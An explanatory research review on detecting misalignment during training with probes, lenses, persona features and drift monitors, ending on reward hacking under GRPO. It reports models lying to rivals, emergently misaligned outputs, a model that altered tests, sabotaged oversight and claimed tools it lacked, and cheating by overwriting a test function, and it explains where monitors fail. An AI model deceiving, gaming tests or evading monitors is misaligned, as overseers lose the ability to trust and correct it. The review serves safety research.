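A lens can change its reading even if the activation stays the same. The logit lens multiplies activations by the unembedding matrix, which also changes during training. A token's score is the product $h \cdot w$ of the activation and the token's output vector. If training turns $h$ into $h'$ and $w$ into $w'$, the score changes by

$$h'\cdot w' - h\cdot w = (h'-h)\cdot w + h'\cdot(w'-w).$$

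Only the first term depends on the activation alone. Suppose the activation after "The keys to the cabinet" is (0.5, 2), and the output vectors are (1, 0.2) for "is" and (0, 0.3) for "are". The scores are 0.9 and 0.6, so the model predicts "is". If training changes the vectors to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same activation gives 0.5 and 2.0, and the model predicts "are". A probe on the activation's second number could have detected the plural subject both before and after this change.

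He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found this kind of gap in real models. By step 512, a linear probe on the last layer of Pythia 6.9B classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly. The model's own verb choices were still at chance, and none of the unembeddings they substituted from other intermediate checkpoints did better. The unembedding changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's pretraining.

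To test for a causal link, they trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. On a task of predicting what kind of word comes next, the gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates, but not until step 2,048 at the slow rate. The final losses were nearly the same.

When a behaviour first appears this early in pretraining, it may therefore show when the output layer caught up and not when the model acquired the information. The same problem affects comparisons of lens readings. In Okada and colleagues' data, five very common tokens, such as the comma and "the", filled 67% of the grid at step 64 and 36% at step 512, and part of that drop could come from the unembedding. The lag mostly ended early in pretraining, though, so it should matter much less for a company that fine-tunes a finished chat model.

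Not every skill shows such a head start. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of names paired with tasks, added distracting words, and asked for the task that went with one name. Over the pretraining of Pythia 1.4B, a probe's accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's own accuracy reached only 0.610. But the researchers could not detect a difference in when the two began to rise. The probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so they could not have seen any earlier lead.

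### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe reads along a fixed direction, so it can fail if training moves the concept to a different direction. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties, including harmful requests and private information, at six layers of two chat models, then applied them unchanged to modified versions of the models. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more for only 1.9% of the probes, while fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did so for 43%.

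The losses occurred at most layers, and no range of depths was free of them. They varied far more with the property being probed than with depth. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for private information had a large drop in performance, compared with 8% of the probes that separated unsafe requests from similarly worded safe ones. New probes trained on the modified models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present in the models.

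In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, so probes may need repair after even a short gap between checkpoints. Both studies repaired old probes without new labels by *realignment*. They ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations $h'$ back to the old ones, $h \approx A h' + c$. The old probe is then applied to $A h' + c$ instead of $h'$. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the activations had changed by more than a rotation.

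Ordinary updates can also make a probe's threshold inaccurate while leaving its ranking of examples intact, as harmful fine-tuning did in Lee and colleagues' models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. In one case the false-alarm rate fell by at least half, which makes a monitor more permissive than its owner intended. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts corrected the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

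A developer who compares checkpoints could mistake such a jump in alarms for the onset of a disposition, but the repairs can also hide a real onset. Resetting a threshold makes sense for a probe that recognises harmful requests, because a harmless request stays harmless at every checkpoint. The sales model's own answers, however, can change from one checkpoint to the next. If the company resets its deception threshold on ordinary sales conversations after the model has begun to mislead customers in them, the misleading answers will count as normal under the new threshold.

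Realignment has the same weakness because it assumes that a prompt's activations should mean the same thing in both checkpoints. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones may remove the change the company is looking for. For example, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor treats drift on neutral prompts as a warning sign, and realigning the model on those prompts would largely cancel the drift.

Refitting the probe at each checkpoint avoids some of these problems. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of RL on coding tasks. On lists of ten pairs, the model's accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a refitted probe showed no clear trend. This suggests that the model could still represent the right answer but gave it less often, much as probes could still detect harmful requests in chat models after fine-tuning had weakened refusal. The evidence is thin, because with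 300 prompts per checkpoint, a fall of that size is only about two standard errors if the samples are independent. The lack of a trend in the probe also doesn't prove that no information was lost. In a related measurement, refitted probes' scores fell from 0.864 to 0.792 and the frozen probe's fell to 0.714, so refitting recovered about half of the frozen probe's loss.

### Probes that seem to lose the truth

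A refitted probe can also fail on a kind of conversation it wasn't trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. After RL, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, which looks as though the model had stopped representing the truth or had hidden it.

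But with an ally, the true value and the answer required by the game are always identical, so the labels can't determine which of the two a probe learns. With a rival they are always opposite. A probe that has learned the required answer will therefore rank nearly every rival case backwards:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}}.$$

An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, the probe recovered the true value from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. That probe was trained on labelled lies, which a developer may not have. The prompt also stated the value, so the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt rather than a belief of the model.

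Jayabahu also compared frozen and refitted probes across 14 system prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The weights never changed, but AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for probes refitted to each prompt and from 0.875 to 1.000 for a single frozen probe. The refitted probes alone would have suggested that some prompts drastically altered how the model represents the truth. But freezing isn't always better. In Gemma, a direction from the original game did worse than chance when the model had to work out the value from a comparison between two numbers, while refitted probes read it perfectly in the deeper layers.

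| Comparison | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B late in coding RL (accuracy, 0.864 at the start) | 0.714 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B under one system prompt (AUROC) | 0.986 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2 9B, value that the model must infer (AUROC) | 0.282 | 1.000 |

The same ambiguity applies to the first row, the only one that compares checkpoints. If the frozen probe becomes less accurate and the refitted one doesn't, the concept may have moved, or the refitted probe may have found a different cue. If only the refitted probe becomes less accurate, the cause is more likely to be the new training labels than the model. Even if both stay accurate, the model's behaviour may have changed. A refitted probe also has no fixed scale, so it might separate misleading from honest answers equally well at steps 100 and 400 even if there were ten times as many misleading ones at step 400.

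Refitting at every checkpoint also requires reliable labels, so a developer would probably run the frozen probe throughout and refit a copy at intervals. Testing both versions on cases where the truth differs from the expected answer would catch the problem in Jayabahu's game. Ordinary validation missed that problem; for the Llama prompt in the table, both probes had been perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with the ally.

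Probe readings also depend on the layer. When Jayabahu's ally-trained probes reversed, they did so only deeper in the network and read the truth perfectly at some earlier layers. In three RL runs with Llama, the truth stayed readable in the middle layers, while the last-layer reading collapsed only as the model came close to lying to the rival every time, so the collapse would have been a late warning of deception.

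### Traces of earlier training in the finished model

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a finished model retains any record of its earlier training, given that activations keep changing as training continues. It compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other was first trained on 1,000 examples of harmful compliance, then given the same safety training. Afterwards, both models refused almost all test requests and gave harmful answers to less than 0.5% of them on average.

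The researchers then used a Jacobian lens to read the models while the models were refusing. They took the lens's top 20 words at four points in each response, and a separate language model counted those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. It didn't count words that only flagged a danger or related to safety. As a further test, the researchers fine-tuned both models on harmful examples.

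| Model size | Harmful answers after 200 harmful examples, safety training only | The same, with earlier harmful training | Extra dangerous words per list, Jacobian lens | Extra dangerous words per list, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5% | 25.4% | 0.111 | −0.006 |
| 4 billion | 32.9% | 44.8% | 0.121 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | 47.3% | 0.100 | 0.035 |

The models with the harmful past had slightly more dangerous words in their readings, about one extra word in every ten lists. The difference was close to zero at the first layer and larger in the middle and later layers. These models also tended to lose their refusals faster. However, at 7 billion parameters that gap was small compared with the variation between runs, and at 4 billion it was gone after 800 examples. An ordinary logit lens showed little of the internal difference, and none in the smallest model.

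Behavioural tests gave nearly the same result for both models in each pair, as they did for Lu and colleagues' web and safety copies before DPO. But an internal reading distinguished the models in each pair before further training made them behave differently. Such a reading might therefore give early warning of how easily a model will lose its refusals, even though it comes from one checkpoint.

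The method is much weaker when a model's training history is unknown. Yang and colleagues knew how they had trained each model and compared it with a twin that differed in one respect. An auditor with a single model would have no such comparison and couldn't interpret the count of dangerous words on its own, because the count also depends on the prompts, the model's size and the lens. Several models of the same family with known histories would give the auditor a basis for comparison, but outsiders rarely have them. The harmful training was also deliberate and concentrated, and something a model picked up gradually might leave fainter traces.

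The count also doesn't show when the harmful training took place. Stecher and colleagues' smaller model had 2,408 active features at the end of training, and the final checkpoint contained no record of which had formed first. They could reconstruct the order only because the earlier checkpoints still existed. A developer who may later want to find out when a disposition emerged therefore has to save checkpoints during training, before knowing which feature or direction will matter.

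## Fine-tuning experiments that time internal signals against misbehaviour

Internal and behavioural warnings are easiest to compare during a short fine-tuning run. Researchers can save a checkpoint every few steps, test the model's behaviour and read its activations at each one, and repeat the run with other random seeds. Nearly all these experiments use emergent misalignment, because a few thousand bad examples can produce it. Researchers need to determine when the misbehaviour began before they can tell whether an internal signal preceded it.

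### When the misbehaviour appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. Any fine-tuning can erode a model's good behaviour a little, so they also trained a copy of each model on secure code. Both copies completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

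Schreiber and Goldstein called misalignment consistent if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure copy with both random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.0 and 1.2 points) met this standard. Three other models had a significant gap with one seed. Both consistently misaligned models have more than 200 billion parameters, but two models are too few to establish a size threshold.

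To date the onset, the researchers worked backwards from the end of each run to the latest checkpoint where the two copies did not differ significantly. They measured how much of the task the model had learned by then as

$$\text{task learned} = \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{end}}},$$

where $S$ is a score for how secure the model's code is. If the score fell from 90 to 20 over the whole run and stood at 25 at some checkpoint, the model had learned 65/70 of the task by then, or 93%. The table covers the seven runs that became misaligned, each about 40 steps long.

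| Last safe step | Task learned by then | Run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed |
| 8 | 100% | DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed |
| 12 | 75.1% | Qwen3-235B, second seed |
| 24 | 96.6% | Qwen3-235B, first seed |
| 28 | 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B, second seed |
| 32 | 100% | Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed |
| 36 | 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed |

In the first DeepSeek run, the gap between the copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. A developer who stopped at step 8 would have kept 93.3% of the skill with a fifth of the training, so the model had learned most of the task before the misalignment emerged. A developer who tested only at the halfway point would have missed the onset.

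Schreiber and Goldstein state that they saved a checkpoint every 5 steps, or 8 per run. But the safe steps in the table are all multiples of 4, and none is a multiple of 5, so the real spacing was probably 4 steps. In that case, the onset in the first DeepSeek run would lie between steps 8 and 12. The discrepancy hardly affects the main finding, since the 93.3% comes from step 8, but it would affect any lead time of a few steps computed from these runs.

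A checkpoint counts as "safe" if 720 completions per copy didn't reveal a significant difference, so a slightly misaligned checkpoint could pass. Because the search runs backwards, one checkpoint that passes by chance near the end of a run can also make the measured onset later. The run with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counts as safe until step 36 of 40, so its measured misalignment lasted for only the last few steps.

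### The date depends on the data and the test

When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from insecure code to reckless medical advice, the gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned nearly disappeared. All 12 models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint after step 4. On average, only 38.6% of the total drop in training loss had happened by the last safe checkpoint. Stopping early enough to avoid misalignment could not preserve 90% of that drop in any model.

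This is probably because the test sentences are about harm and safety, and reckless medical advice is itself harmful. A model that learns to give such advice also learns some of what the test measures. Insecure code is less related to the test, so the model has to generalise more before its score falls.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found little sign of a separate late stage. In most of its runs, including one that trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. A gradual rise can still look like a late onset if only a large difference is statistically significant, much as all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump.

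The measured onset of misbehaviour can shift by almost the entire run depending on the behavioural test. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run that passed the alignment test until step 36, truthfulness began declining around step 3, when the model had learned 5.9% of the task. An internal alarm at step 10 would therefore be 26 steps early by the alignment test but about 7 steps late by TruthfulQA.

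In most other runs where truthfulness fell, it fell only after the model had learned the task. The researchers describe two patterns. A model may master the narrow task first and then generalise from it, or it may learn something general from the start, such as being deceptive, and perform the task as a special case. Early stopping works only for the first pattern, and nobody can yet tell beforehand which one a run will follow.

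The insurance company's sales call transcripts resemble bad medical advice more than insecure code, because they show someone misleading a customer. The company should therefore not count on a long period when its model sells well and stays honest.

### What a safe checkpoint may hide

A model can pass the test at a safe checkpoint and still misbehave when prompted to. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models system prompts that invited bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil, and counted completions that scored 3 or lower as misaligned. Under the "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained insecure copy. Most of the early-stopped model's vulnerability therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general.

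Qwen3-235B, by contrast, gave 43% to 48% misaligned completions under the malicious, evil and insecure-code prompts even when its training was stopped early. That is close to the 52% to 53% of the fully trained version and far above the 21% to 27% of the secure copy. Stopping early seems to have hidden this model's misalignment without preventing it. The disposition was probably there before the ordinary test detected it, which is when an internal reading would be most useful.

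OpenAI's closed fine-tuning service returns only the finished GPT-4o model, so customers can't choose a checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### A feature that responds to a little bad data

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, looked for such an internal signal in GPT-4o. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of the base model. They then ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on incorrect advice, and ranked the features by how much their activity rose.

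A feature's rise alone could be a side effect, so they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and checked whether it became misaligned. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the *toxic persona*. Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made fine-tuned models behave better. Its rise perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones among those they examined, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they had selected the feature using some of the same models.

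This is the feature that responded when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. In that experiment, the researchers kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones.

| | Health advice | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data at which the feature clearly rose | 5% | 5% |
| Bad data sufficient for some measured misalignment | 25% | 75% |

A separate model was trained for each proportion of bad data, and the feature was measured only at the end of training. The result therefore shows the feature's sensitivity, but not how far ahead of misbehaviour it appears during training. Measuring that lead time would require reading the feature and testing the model's behaviour at every checkpoint of a single run.

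It is also unclear whether to count the 5% models as false alarms. The feature rose in these models, but they finished training without any measured misalignment. The alarm was wrong if it was meant to predict misbehaviour in that run, but right if it was meant to detect contaminated data. A developer who stopped every run in which the feature rose would stop some that would have ended well.

In one case, an internal feature pointed to a real problem that the main test for misalignment missed. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers that cheated on coding tasks, for example by altering the tests. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. In other tests, the model trained to cheat more often claimed to have used tools it lacked, sabotaged oversight and invented facts.

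Even so, a broader behavioural test was enough to find the problem. The toxic persona feature was also a poor guide to what kind of problem it was. Steering GPT-4o with that feature did not increase its false claims about tools, but steering it with a different feature, which responds to characters lying to each other, increased them.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies the feature whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. It normally responds at the start of the assistant's turn and to clear, practical explanations. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent. Suppressing it in the original model caused little misalignment. A monitor could track this feature alongside one whose activity rises, since opposite changes in the two would be harder to attribute to the choice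 of prompts than a change in one alone.

Neither feature is yet part of an early warning system for training, which OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes only as something future work could develop. The researchers also acknowledge that their case was easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that elicited it, and compared models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning run. A search that used only the fine-tuning data still placed the toxic persona feature among the top 100, but a developer would have had to recognise which of those 100 features mattered.

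### Seven directions, read every ten steps

Nghiem and colleagues made the missing comparison over training time by reading the activations and testing the behaviour at the same checkpoints. Their seven frozen directions represent honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking, helpfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. They combined each prompt with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side. The trait's direction was the difference between the two mean activations, scaled to length 1. All the readings came from the last token of the input, at one layer about halfway up the network. They chose this layer because steering with the directions there changed the model's answers strongly without making them incoherent.

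If $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation on their 115 neutral prompts at checkpoint $k$, the drift along trait $t$ is

$$\Delta_t^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)}\rVert},$$

where $d_t$ is the trait's direction and $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning. Dividing by the length of $\bar h^{(0)}$ makes models with large and small activations comparable.

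For example, suppose the average moves from (3, 4) to (2, 4.5). The change is (−1, 0.5), and the starting average has length 5. If harmlessness is the direction (1, 0) and power-seeking is (−0.6, 0.8), the drifts are −0.2 and +0.2. The model has moved away from harmlessness and towards power-seeking, even though none of the prompts asked about either.

A single axis, which combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs. But position along that axis wasn't enough to identify misalignment. Of two LLaMA runs that had moved equally far along it, the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtly wrong professional advice gave 29.2%. Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the percentage of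 misaligned answers from all seven drifts.

They calibrated the monitor separately for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs on four datasets. They then tested it on three new datasets with three random seeds each. The 36 test runs had 13 checkpoints each, for a total of 468. Of these, 217 were dangerous (more than 6% misaligned answers) and 251 were safe. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the safe ones (2.0%).

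The labels seem fairly reliable. When the researchers regraded the answers from the final checkpoints with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o, all 36 runs kept the same label. The monitor's alarms also agreed with a separate test of 140 prompts at 96.4% of the checkpoints.

### How early the alarm came

Of the 36 runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm came before the onset in 4 of these, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, and the alarm's mean lead was 0.4 steps and its median lead was 0.

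The published error counts are enough to work out how these leads arose. Three alarms came one checkpoint (10 steps) early and one came two checkpoints early, which accounts for all five false alarms. Four alarms came one checkpoint late, which accounts for all four misses. So every error the monitor made on these datasets came from an early or late alarm in a run that did become dangerous.

The timing errors were also consistent across seeds. All three LLaMA runs on risky financial advice had early alarms, while all three Gemma runs on misleading professional advice had late ones. This suggests that the monitor slightly overestimated misalignment in the LLaMA runs and underestimated it in the Gemma runs. A developer couldn't rely on the ten-step lead in the LLaMA runs without knowing in advance whether to expect an early or late alarm.

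The design also made a long lead unlikely. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the *current* rate of misaligned answers and used the same 6% threshold for the alarm and the onset, so a perfect monitor would raise the alarm exactly at the onset in every run. The result therefore doesn't rule out earlier warning signs in the activations. To look for them, researchers could train the regression to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later, or lower the alarm threshold and count the extra false alarms.

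The measured onset of misbehaviour is uncertain. With 72 answers and a true rate of 6%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so chance could easily move the onset by a checkpoint. The ten-step spacing between checkpoints adds to this uncertainty. Distinguishing a small lead from no lead would require more closely spaced checkpoints and more test questions.

To compare depths, the researchers refitted the monitor at four candidate layers in each model. The AUROC varied by only about 0.01 between layers in LLaMA and Gemma, but in Mistral and Qwen it dropped more noticeably at layers other than the chosen one. They compared accuracy but not timing, so we can't tell whether a monitor at a shallower or deeper layer would have crossed its alarm line at an earlier checkpoint.

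### Simpler signals on the same runs

Nghiem and colleagues also tried other signals on the 468 checkpoints. The closest alternative is the *persona vector*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a difference in means for a character trait, which a developer can extract automatically from a written description of the trait. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector from the released prompts by comparing activations on 1,000 quality-filtered pairs of evil and helpful responses. They then tracked how far each checkpoint drifted along that vector.

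| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main axis of the seven drifts only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Overall size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
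| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Training loss is the weakest signal, which makes sense because a model can learn harmless and harmful data equally well. The persona vector misses few dangerous checkpoints but flags a quarter of the safe ones. This result comes from a rebuilt version that uses only one trait, so it doesn't show how well a set of persona vectors would do.

The advantage of the seven directions depends partly on the random forest. With linear regression, the method used for the persona vector in the table, the seven directions missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, flagged 21.1% of safe ones, and had an AUROC of 0.936. Another non-linear method, which had a higher AUROC than the random forest on the calibration data, flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints. The 2.0% figure may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

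The choice of directions mattered too. The same random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. With only the honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility directions, it made as many errors as with the full set of seven that included them.

A stricter control compared runs that differed only in the answers. The researchers took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a sensible answer to every prompt. After training on the reckless answers, 7.4% to 26.4% of responses were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the sensible ones. In LLaMA, the harmless training still caused 72% as much drift as the harmful training, so a monitor that measured only the size of the drift would have had trouble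 telling the two apart. The seven-direction monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. Most of its misses were in Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

### When the training set-up changes

These results come from low-rank adaptation with settings close to those used for calibration. Under full fine-tuning, the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints, and the drift levelled off by step 10. Of the 468 checkpoints in those runs, 382 were already dangerous. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, which left almost no time for a warning before the model became dangerous.

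The monitor's performance on new models was harder to predict. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a monitor on the four smaller models and applied it to two models with 14 billion parameters. On Phi-4, it missed no dangerous checkpoints and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though the calibration set included a smaller Qwen 2.5 model. Recalibrating on the larger Qwen reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

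The most serious failure came when the model was misaligned before fine-tuning began. The monitor raised no alarm at any threshold the researchers tried, probably because the drift formula measures change from the starting model. If that model already misbehaves and further training changes it little, the drift stays small. Recalibration did not fix this. With the line at 6%, the new monitor flagged every safe checkpoint. Even its best compromise, with the line at 22%, missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. A developer who starts from someone else's model therefore has to test that model's behaviour first.

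Long runs cause false alarms because harmless drift accumulates. In runs of 626 steps on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the step number and the average drift per step reduced this to at most 2.8% for each model, without missing dangerous checkpoints in equally long harmful runs. Alarms that used all seven directions and the step number were less reliable, and one version flagged 95% of the harmless LLaMA checkpoints.

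The monitor also needs examples of misalignment for calibration. When the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets from calibration, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, which left few dangerous examples for most models, it missed 68%. An insurance company that has never produced a misaligned model would therefore have to produce several deliberately to calibrate the monitor.

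### Signals in the weights, and a failed replication

A monitor can also look at the weights directly, without running any prompts. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger compared weight updates during fine-tuning with a direction in weight space associated with misalignment. If $\Delta\theta$ is the update and $m$ the direction, the signal is their cosine similarity,

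$$\cos(\Delta\theta, m) = \frac{\Delta\theta\cdot m}{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}.$$

A signal based on the direction in which the weights move, not how far they move, can detect emergent misalignment during training without a behavioural test, but the evidence is limited to models with about 7 billion parameters. The baselines of Nghiem and colleagues suggest why direction could matter. A detector using the total size of the weight change missed half of all dangerous checkpoints, and taking into account how that change was distributed across the layers reduced the misses to 17%.

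A less successful weight signal looks for a sudden turn in the path that training takes. Edward Turner and colleagues reported such a turn in 2025, around the point where a small adapter made a model misaligned, and interpreted it as a phase transition. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With $v_t$ as the adapter's weights at step $t$, they computed

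$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

The value of $c_t$ is −1 when training moves straight ahead, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 when it doubles back. A right-angled turn, such as the path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), gives 0.

They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, and repeated the experiment in reverse order. The first phase had a spike at step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in misaligned answers. Later phases had several peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. Gradient size, another signal from the earlier work, had only one spike near step 200, which they considered spurious. Gradients were smaller during training on sound advice, so this signal reflected the current data more than the model's disposition.

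Rao and colleagues also ran into a problem with the data. At first, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model, and a second round of risky advice didn't make it misaligned again. The sound answers turned out to be much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model. Much of the apparent realignment had come from response length.

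The replication covers one model and mainly one dataset, and the researchers compared the curves without reporting a correlation. It is evidence against using sharp turns in the adapter weights as a warning sign. It doesn't contradict the seven-direction monitor, which measures movement along fixed directions in activation space and doesn't depend on a sudden turn.

But the length problem could affect any monitor that researchers calibrate on good and bad answers. If the bad answers are shorter, the monitor may learn to detect when a model is about to give a short answer. Nghiem and colleagues read the activations before the model writes anything, which keeps answer length out of the average. Fine-tuning could still teach the model to prepare a shorter answer, and the activations at the last input token might reflect that. Matched prompts don't exclude this, so a control run should match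 answer lengths as well. The same check would be useful for OpenAI's finding that 120 examples of secure code could realign a misaligned GPT-4o.

### Sensitivity, lead time and robustness

No method does best on all three counts. The toxic-persona feature has the best evidence of sensitivity, since it responded to amounts of bad data that left the behavioural score at zero. But nobody has measured when it responds within a run, and its evidence comes mostly from fine-tuned versions of one model. The seven-direction monitor has been timed, and its typical lead over misbehaviour was zero. It is accurate in familiar conditions, but its thresholds can fail badly in new ones.

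Behavioural tests are easier to carry over to another model or training method, because a misaligned answer means much the same thing whoever trained the model. But one test can miss misalignment that another would catch. Switching between two reasonable tests moved the measured onset from about step 3 to after step 36, and adversarial prompts brought out misalignment in a checkpoint that had passed the ordinary test.

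None of these experiments compares an internal monitor with a more sensitive behavioural alarm at the same false-alarm rate. In Nghiem and colleagues' runs, three bad answers out of 72 would have crossed a 3% behavioural threshold, so sampling noise would often have triggered the alarm.

Lead time may matter less in fine-tuning than it first appears. If a company saves its checkpoints and nobody uses the model during training, an alarm that comes ten steps late wastes only ten steps of computing, because the company can go back to an earlier checkpoint and test it more thoroughly. Never detecting the misalignment is much worse, because the company would then release the model.

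This is a reason to use the internal reading to decide when to run a fuller behavioural test, as Nghiem and colleagues recommend. The company could set the internal threshold low and accept false alarms, since each would only lead to an extra test. It should also run the full test at fixed intervals and before release, in case the monitor is badly calibrated for the company's model.

The monitor saves work only if the company fine-tunes often. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it with 12 runs per model and behaviourally tested every checkpoint of each run. Counting only the tests, a company that did the same would need more than 12 further similar runs before it saved any work. For a single sales model, testing every checkpoint directly would take less work, and the company could spend the remaining effort on better questions.

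## Monitoring during reinforcement learning and at AI developers

In the fine-tuning experiments, someone could have read every bad answer before the model learned from it. This isn't possible in reinforcement learning, because the model writes the answers itself during training, which reinforces whichever ones score well. Suppose the insurance company stops using transcripts and instead trains the sales model on conversations with simulated customers, rewarding it for each sale. There are no misleading pitches at the start, but if the model produces one and it leads to a sale, that pitch becomes training data.

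### How a rare trick spreads

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and every answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

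Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used groups of 16 answers to coding problems. Code that ran earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3.0. The model could also pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. If 15 honest attempts fail and one answer cheats, the average reward is 0.69. The advantage, measured in standard deviations from that average, is 3.87 for the cheating answer and −0.26 for each honest one. If eight of the honest attempts succeeded, the advantage of cheating would be only 0.88.

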